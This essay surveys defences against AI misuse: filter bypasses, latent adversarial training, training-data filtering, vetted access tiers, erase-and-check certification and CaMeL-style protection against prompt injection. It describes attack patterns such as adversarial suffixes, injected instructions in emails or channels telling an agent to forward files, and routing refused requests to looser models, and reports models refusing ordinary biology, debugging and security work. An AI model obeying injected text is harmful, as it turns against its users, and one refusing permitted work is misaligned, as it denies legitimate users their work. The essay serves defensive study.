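Repairing a filter can make it depend on predicting attacks again. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures protection against an attack that Anthropic already knew about. The exchange classifier was a better repair because it removed a blind spot that attackers could have exploited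 with many different disguises.

Other companies have tried a first filter that checks only the topic of a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first filter for biological risks sends any conversation it identifies as being about biology to a stronger filter. To avoid that second filter, an attacker has to hide the whole subject, not just the harmful purpose. The second filter still has to separate dangerous biology from harmless questions, such as homework.

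### A theory of unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) analyses mathematically when training a classifier against known attacks also protects it against unknown ones. The paper's experiments use images, so applying the theory to language-model filters is an analogy.

Let N(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that an attacker can use. The loss of a classifier f is its average worst case:

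L_N(f) = the average over x of the largest loss f suffers on any version in N(x)

The defender trains against a set S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The defender needs to know how much larger L_T can be than L_S.

Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part h that turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and a part that decides from those features. They define variation as the distance an attacker can move the features:

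V(h, N) = the average over x of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

They then prove that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ C · V(h, T)

where C depends on how sharply the decision and the loss can change when the features move. If no alteration in T moves the features much, an unforeseen attack can't do much more damage than a foreseen one.

The defender doesn't know T, so he can't measure V(h, T). He can measure V(h, S) instead, which is enough if V(h, T) is never more than s(V(h, S)) for some function s, which Dai and colleagues call an expansion function. With invented numbers, suppose C is 0.5, the known attacks move the features by 0.2, and unknown attacks can move them at most three times as far. The extra loss is then at most 0.5 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3.

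The theory also shows that this hope fails if the defender trains only on unaltered inputs. V(h, S) is then zero for every classifier, so it gives no information about other inputs, and in general no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for simple linear features and certain limits on pixel changes, but say it is unclear whether this holds for neural networks. For a language-model filter, T would have to include every disguise that leaves the content usable. Nobody has shown that restricting how far the training disguises move the filter's features also restricts how far all the others can move them. There are also theoretical limits on what any filter can detect.

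The theory suggests penalising the classifier during training for variation over the known attacks. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One classifier's accuracy against the worst of several attack types rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Even with this training, the classifier fails in about seven cases out of eight when the attacker can choose among the attacks.

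### Attacking the activations in training

Stephen Casper and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the model's activations instead of altering its training inputs:

choose the model's parameters to minimise the average over x of the largest loss ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y) over all δ no longer than ε

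Here h is the early part of the network, g is the rest, y is the desired output, and δ is a disturbance that the developers add between the two parts. For each example, they find the most damaging δ within the limit ε, then adjust the model so that it still behaves as intended. They don't need to know which prompt would cause the disturbance. If an undiscovered jailbreak works by shifting the activations in a way that the training covered, the model may already resist it. Casper and colleagues found that the method usually protected against unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary adversarial training in image and text tasks.

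The limit ε works like a capability bound, but nobody can check it against what attackers can do. A new prompt may move the activations further than ε, and many of the disturbances used in training may not correspond to any prompt that anyone could write.

Cunningham and colleagues group latent adversarial training with "short-circuiting", another method from 2024 that trains a model through its internal activations. Their own probes read the activations without changing the model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that new training algorithms made models more robust during 2025, but that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, in which they feed a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards.

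### Leaving a margin for unknown disguises

A developer can also protect against unknown disguises by blocking at a lower score. Suppose a filter gives an openly harmful exchange a score of 90 and blocks anything above 50. A disguise then has to lower the score by at least 40 to get past the filter. If the filter blocks anything above 20, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 70, whatever method the attacker uses.

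Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and says this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its list of cybersecurity uses to allow or block prohibits ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with permission, is classed as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 also blocks. The requests blocked by the safety margin are mostly "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but sometimes include ordinary debugging.

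Anthropic tried to avoid this problem for requests about developing advanced AI models by hiding the safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce few false positives. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Kerckhoffs would have objected to the hidden version for a different reason, since it was safe to make it narrow only as long as attackers didn't notice it.

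### What the filter costs ordinary users

In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final 2026 system flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, it would flag 50,000 out of 100 million queries. If one query in a million is real misuse, 100 of those 100 million are misuse. Even if the system caught all 100, only 0.2% of its flags would be correct, and the other 49,900 would fall on legitimate users.

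The share of flags that are correct depends on how common misuse is, which nobody knows precisely. If one exchange in 10,000 were misuse, at most 20% of flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be misuse. A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. It can justify withholding one answer, but a company that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly be punishing innocent people.

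Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement is smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, where their version of the older filters refused 0.073% of production queries. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage system 0.036%, both slightly less than the final system.

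An average over all traffic also hides how much more often the filter flags some subjects than others. If 1% of the 100 million exchanges concerned biology and all 50,000 flags were on those exchanges, the filter would flag 5% of biology exchanges. The rate was far higher for Fable 5 at its launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use it sooner. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in another test.

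Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which limits both the harm from wrongly flagging a request and the help an attacker gets. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it doesn't report how many the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened protection. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so most professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their research.

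Attackers can also learn about the filter from its refusals, so Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those its biology classifier stops. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes probing the filter more expensive, but biologists also pay it when the filter blocks their legitimate questions.

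## Can developers withhold what every attacker needs?

A content filter has to recognise dangerous material each time it appears. Developers can also act earlier, in two ways that don't depend on how anyone words a request. They can build a model that lacks the dangerous expertise an attacker needs, or build a fully capable one and let only vetted people use it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

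A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining leaves the model lastingly ignorant of it. They chose biology and designed a two-stage filter.

The first stage searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged dangerous, so a document that mentioned pathogens only in passing could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little,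 so they deleted everything the first stage caught from the main collection, about 8% of its documents, and used the classifier only on the data for the last part of some models' training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They tested the models on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

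Filtering did best against retraining, which anyone with a copy of a model can do. Several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, can usually undo methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore any of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is probably because suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

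That resistance holds only against attackers with limited capabilities. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.06% as much text as the models' original training. A government laboratory could use far more of both. Attacks that directly disturbed the models' activations were also surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the harder version.

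The filter gives no protection when the attacker supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering. No defence the researchers tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

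O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can search for the text could read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a stronger model can compare fifty papers or work out why an experiment failed, because an attacker who can find the papers may not be able to do either.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also withholds dangerous knowledge from vaccine researchers who need it, so a developer who wants to serve both them and the public has to train more than one model. With newer methods, the developer trains a single model but confines the dangerous knowledge to a part that can be removed.

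Training changes a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text labelled as dangerous changes only a designated group of parameters, which the developer later removes. Labelling mistakes matter less than with an ordinary filter. In a test with an artificial two-language dataset, very little knowledge from documents the labels missed ended up in the rest of the model. When the researchers removed biology learned from Wikipedia, the method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of removal. It also resisted retraining but needs somewhat more computing.

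*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer reserves some experts for hazardous knowledge and controls which parameters each kind of text can change:

hazardous text changes the reserved experts and the router

general text changes the original experts and the router

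The router normally scores every expert and picks the highest-scoring one. During training on general text, the developer sets the reserved experts' scores to −∞, so the router can never pick them and the original experts learn to process that text without them. According to the paper, any hazardous knowledge already in the original experts then decays. But the parameters that all tokens share stay frozen, so this training can't remove hazardous knowledge stored in them.

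Developers could also leave the removable part in place for some customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a method for producing several versions of a model from one training run by adding separate modules for dual-use subjects (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this closely matched the results of filtering, and larger models separated the subjects better. If the method also works in commercial models, a developer could switch on a virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, though someone would still have to decide which laboratories qualify.

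### Full capability for vetted users

Anthropic already makes such decisions, but by relaxing filters instead of adding modules. It based its public model, Fable 5, on Mythos 5. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too risky to release. In April 2026 it gave a small group of organisations access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing. By June, about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

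In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, and that approved applicants are now placed in one of three tiers and get fewer blocks. The requirements in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

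| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Proof of identity; an answer within a few days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Proof of the business, login that resists phishing; up to a few weeks |
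| Specialized Access | Also tests of systems such as power grids and flight control | A small group of organisations authorised to test such systems | Review together with the US government |

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under each tier's settings on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The tier therefore greatly affects what a customer can do, but the test doesn't measure how hard it is for someone to obtain a tier they shouldn't have.

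Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a similar two-tier system at OpenAI, which vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models.

Access for biologists has come more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and that it had enrolled the first participants.

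### Why restrict biology so widely?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains why the company restricted a wide range of dual-use biology, most notably in Fable 5. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards concentrated on stopping novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer be sure of this for its newer models, which can assist with complex research.

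The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. In one case, classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones refused, and Anthropic judged that he got little more than clerical help.

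In the other three cases, the classifiers let most of the work proceed because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. One customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The work concerned weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably infer a user's intent from highly technical requests, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

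These cases support the first half of that conclusion well. Filters work on content, and the same experimental plan can serve a vaccine or a weapon. The cases also show a limit of filtering training data, because Claude mostly helped with designing studies, analysing results and writing, which are skills a model also learns from harmless science. The second half is harder to assess because Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check whether it judged the research correctly. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

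### What the restrictions cost

Ordinary medical research can look dangerous. As Anthropic acknowledges, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Researchers doing similar work today get a weaker model unless Anthropic has approved them.

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the critic Cremieux argues that if every future model had to follow Fable 5's launch rules, people couldn't ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and research into new treatments could slow down. Anthropic's August revision dealt with much of the first complaint, but the second still applies to anyone outside the access programmes.

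Security workers face the same problem, since Fable 5 also blocked penetration testing and some harmless security work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version has 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because it is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. It still isn't allowed to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities, although security testers sometimes need one to show that a flaw is real.

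Vetting reduces this burden for those who pass, so it falls mostly on those who can't apply. Independent testers are ineligible for Red Team Access, however good their records. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The company declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. A private firm is therefore deciding which hospitals and power companies get the best defensive tools, and the public can't fully check its choices.

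### How attackers can get access anyway

Vetting doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but it relies on the person using an account being the person the company approved. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a criminal used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through a service that resold access in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days.

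A verified account should be harder to replace than those were, because the attacker would need another organisation that can pass the checks. The company can therefore impose a penalty that matters, which it can't do with random checks on anonymous users. It has to notice the misuse first, so monitoring is important. The cyber programme generally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring. But Help Net Security reports a temporary exception for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with no data retention, and the chikungunya researchers' service had used the same kind of arrangement to hide what the researchers were doing.

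Insiders are harder to stop, and the risk grows with the number of people admitted. As an invented example, suppose 200 organisations each give 20 employees access, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one incident in a year is about 33%. With 5,000 organisations, it is almost 100%. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic expects many companies to qualify for the lowest tier, so it needs stronger blocks there than in a tier with few members.

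An honest employee can also work for a dishonest institution. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Background checks on the scientists would have found nothing wrong, so vetting has to cover the institution and what it does with the results.

### Rival models and open models

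Even perfect vetting controls access to only one company's models. An attacker needs a model that is good enough, but it can come from any company. The service that resold Claude to virologists began sending rival models with looser safeguards the requests that Claude would refuse. The service's developers tested the system to make sure that such requests never reached Claude.

Open-weight models remove the access step because anyone can download their parameters. Their developers can't recall the copies, monitor users or close accounts. O'Brien and colleagues, citing research from 2024, put these models about six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is old for such a fast-moving field. It also describes general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

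Filtering training data is most useful for open models because its effect stays with every copy. But it protects the public only if every developer of capable open models does it. If nine developers filter out dangerous biology and a tenth doesn't, an attacker will download the tenth developer's model.

Attackers can also combine models. A contractor used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but designed the system to run on local models. Anthropic banned his account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the agency could keep using the system.

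### What is a short lead worth?

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that an attacker couldn't do with something else:

benefit of withholding = expected harm with the withheld model − expected harm with the best alternative the attacker can get

Suppose the first figure is 80 and the best open model gives 30, so withholding prevents 50. If a new open model gives 75, withholding prevents only 5, while legitimate researchers lose almost as much as before unless they can use the open model too. A developer should therefore review each restriction as alternatives improve. If open models lag nine months behind the developer's, withholding each new model still delays attackers' access to every new dangerous capability by nine months, as long as the developer stays ahead.

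Restricting access may also lengthen the lead. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers, but this is hard to do if they can't query the model. Anthropic reports unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven laboratories in China since February, all aimed at models on general release. It says it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, though it can report only what it detected.

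The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Glasswing was meant to give them time to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500. More than 33,000 are rated critical or high severity.

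Fixing these vulnerabilities has been slower. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about 1,550 a month since April. At that pace, if each patch fixed one vulnerability, defenders would fix about 18,600 in a year, little more than half of the most serious ones. This estimate is rough because the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, but it is consistent with Anthropic (2026), which said on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company also announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for operators of critical infrastructure.

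A short lead over open models probably helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to every customer, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before anyone benefits. If open models catch up within a year, most of the protection will have to come from preparations already under way, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles of general-purpose protective equipment.

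## Can protection be proved for every possible attack?

A test of a safeguard covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every attack in a defined class, but none outside it. To be useful, the class must be narrow enough for a proof to work and wide enough to include what real attackers do, which is hard to achieve for language models.

### Deleting tokens until the original request appears

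In 2023, researchers showed that attackers could get chatbots to answer harmful requests by adding a string of apparently meaningless text. Twenty added tokens could cut the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 handled correctly to 16%, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their response was erase-and-check, which they describe as the first defence against such attacks with a certified guarantee. It works with any filter that labels a text as harmful or harmless:

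1. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It deletes the last token and runs the filter on the rest, then does the same with the last two tokens, and so on up to a maximum of d.
3. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. With α standing for the added text, the guarantee is:

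if the filter flags P, then erase-and-check flags P + α, for every α of at most d tokens

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found α. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings, and the procedure covers all of them in 21 checks.

The guaranteed detection rate is at least the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests, so Kumar and colleagues could find a lower bound without running any attacks. That accuracy was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test requests, but with so few requests the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. When d was 20, both versions let through at least 97% of harmless prompts.

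The cost rises steeply as the class of attacks grows. If the added tokens can be anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the procedure has to try every way of deleting up to d of them:

number of checks = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. For 100 tokens and d = 3, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751.

| Where the attacker can add up to three tokens | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
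|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

When the tokens could be scattered, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds for d = 2, 4.6 seconds for d = 4, and 28 seconds for d = 6.

Every extra check also adds a chance of refusing a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 298 checks would block 26%. DistilBERT did much better, passing 99.2% of harmless prompts when d was 6. Kumar and colleagues had trained it to accept shortened harmless prompts. They hadn't trained Llama 2 this way, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew. They also built faster versions of the procedure. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of the attacks in their tests, but it loses the guarantee.

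The guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens to P, which is a more serious limitation than the computation required. If an attacker rewords his request, translates it or turns it into a story, deleting tokens won't recover P. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. Two years later, Rando and colleagues saw "little hope" of principled defences for language models as long as nobody can formally define the attacker's goal or limit the inputs he can use. They recommended working on smaller problems that researchers can define exactly.

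### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

One such problem is indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads. An agent is an AI system that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, asks what happens if someone emails an assistant and tells it to forward all its user's mail. A successful injection is easier to define than "harm", because a program can check whether the agent took an action that its user's request didn't call for.

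CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't try to recognise hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A planner model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program. A reader model extracts information from outside data but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

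Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. The agent would proceed as follows:

1. The planner writes a program with three steps, which are to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. The interpreter fetches the channel's messages and labels them untrusted.
3. The reader finds an address in the messages. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from them.
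4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for the messaging tool, which requires a trusted recipient. The address fails the test. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

If a stranger posts an instruction in the channel to forward the user's files, the planner never receives it, and the program contains no step that forwards files. If the stranger instead posts a false address for Bob, the reader may well return it. The program is unchanged, but one of its values is wrong, and only the policy prevents the message from going to the stranger. The policy also stops the message when the address is genuine, so the user has to confirm the address or type it in.

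The class of attacks here is very wide because the stranger can write anything. The design only limits where his text can go.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL so that it checks a plan before running any of it. They express the policy in the example as a formula:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program". A model checker is software that explores all those paths and either confirms the formula or returns a path that breaks it. The planner can use that path to write a better plan. The check treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

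### What the protection costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with hostile instructions planted in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched on and off, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table adds up their results for GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, the two models they used with both systems. Some CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals differ.

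| System | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 67 of 96 (70%) | 2 of 864 |

Other tests in 2026 also found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but also stops many legitimate tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with a small Claude model. That test contained no attacks, so every task the policies blocked was a false refusal.

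Policies cause only part of this loss. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without any policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate still fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, because the planner has to write the whole program before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already includes that step. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as planners improve. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests another design-based protection, reports a loss of 13.9 points under strict rules and 8.6 in an interactive version.

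In the benchmark, turning on CaMeL's policies lost 30 of 66 completed tasks but stopped only attacks that had succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs. Garby and colleagues explain that so few succeeded because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include. Separating the planner from the reader was therefore usually enough. However, researchers wrote these attacks in advance, and a real attacker could choose the remaining combinations. The policies are valuable mainly against attacks that aren't in the benchmark, and defenders can rely on them against those attacks only if the argument behind the policies is correct.

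### Does the proof match the software?

Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers never proved that its interpreter tracks data correctly. They found cases in which information from a secret value reached another value without the secret value's label, and another leak in ordinary code outside the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

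Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved a property called noninterference for every program in it. Leaving out the technical details, the property for untrusted data is:

P(result | untrusted data u) = P(result | untrusted data v), for every u and v

Here "result" means anything the agent does that is supposed to depend only on trusted information. Changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any such result, except by preventing the program from finishing. The formula uses probabilities because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem, which applies to the same interpreter that runs the agents.

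A banking agent with no exceptions to this rule could never pay a bill that arrived in a file. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command, which a program uses to mark a particular piece of data as trusted. Both successful attacks on Randori involved one task, in which the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file that the attacker controlled. The theorem still held, because the program had explicitly endorsed the file's contents. Removing the command blocks this attack, but it lowered the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

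A proof about one agent may also fail when several agents work together. In many systems, a central agent hands out tasks to specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even when CaMeL protects every agent in it, because text that one agent treats as data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every such system has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested each arrangement on 949 attacks per model.

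| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. Their argument shows that multi-CaMeL's design is secure if its interpreter works correctly, but they acknowledge that it uses CaMeL's interpreter and so inherits some of its tracking gaps.

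### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL protects users against third parties, and its threat model treats the user's prompt as trusted. If a user asks an agent to write ransomware, the planner's program is the attack. Every value that comes from the user carries a trusted label, and no stranger has interfered, so the system can satisfy its guarantee perfectly while it helps a criminal. Making the proof stronger wouldn't change this, because the theorem concerns who controls the agent and not what that person wants. (An outsider who hijacks somebody else's agent is also misusing an AI system, and CaMeL does protect against him.)

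An agent's operator can add rules that bind the user. Nikolaou and colleagues tested an agent for a company's security team, whose rules required it to confirm which computer was affected and get approval before disconnecting it. When a user claimed to be short of time and asked the agent to skip the approval, CaMeLoT caught the faulty plan before it ran. This works for rules about actions, such as "no payment above this amount without a second signature". It doesn't help much when a chatbot user wants nerve agent instructions, because the only action is answering. A rule against that answer would depend on a filter to recognise dangerous content, and nobody has proved such filters reliable.

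Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who propose patterns that "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A company can accept this restriction for an agent that handles invoices, but people use general-purpose chatbots because they can attempt almost any task.

### Limiting what harmless answers add up to

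A user who wants dangerous information may not need a jailbreak, because he can ask a series of innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, David Glukhov and colleagues (2024) judge this attacker's success by what he can infer, whether or not any single answer breaks the rules. They argue that a safe system has to limit the total amount of forbidden information its answers reveal.

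A simplified version of the idea measures uncertainty in bits, where N equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ N bits:

leakage = uncertainty about the forbidden fact before the answers − uncertainty after them

Suppose an attacker has 10 bits of uncertainty about which of 1,024 equally plausible procedures works. If the developer limits leakage to 2 bits, about 256 candidates remain, which is still a long search. To guarantee this limit over 20 answers, the developer has to keep the average leakage to 0.1 bits per answer, beyond what earlier answers revealed. If the average were half a bit, 20 answers could reveal which procedure works.

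This kind of limit works regardless of how the attacker words or orders his questions, but its protection depends on what he already knows. A chemist who has narrowed the 1,024 procedures down to four needs only 2 bits, so he can get the rest of the answer under a limit that would stop a novice. The developer therefore has to assume some level of prior knowledge, which nobody can measure for an unknown user. The developer also has to add up the answers across all of a person's accounts, and can't count those from rival companies' models. Monitoring for requests split across conversations is a practical way to pursue the same aim, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

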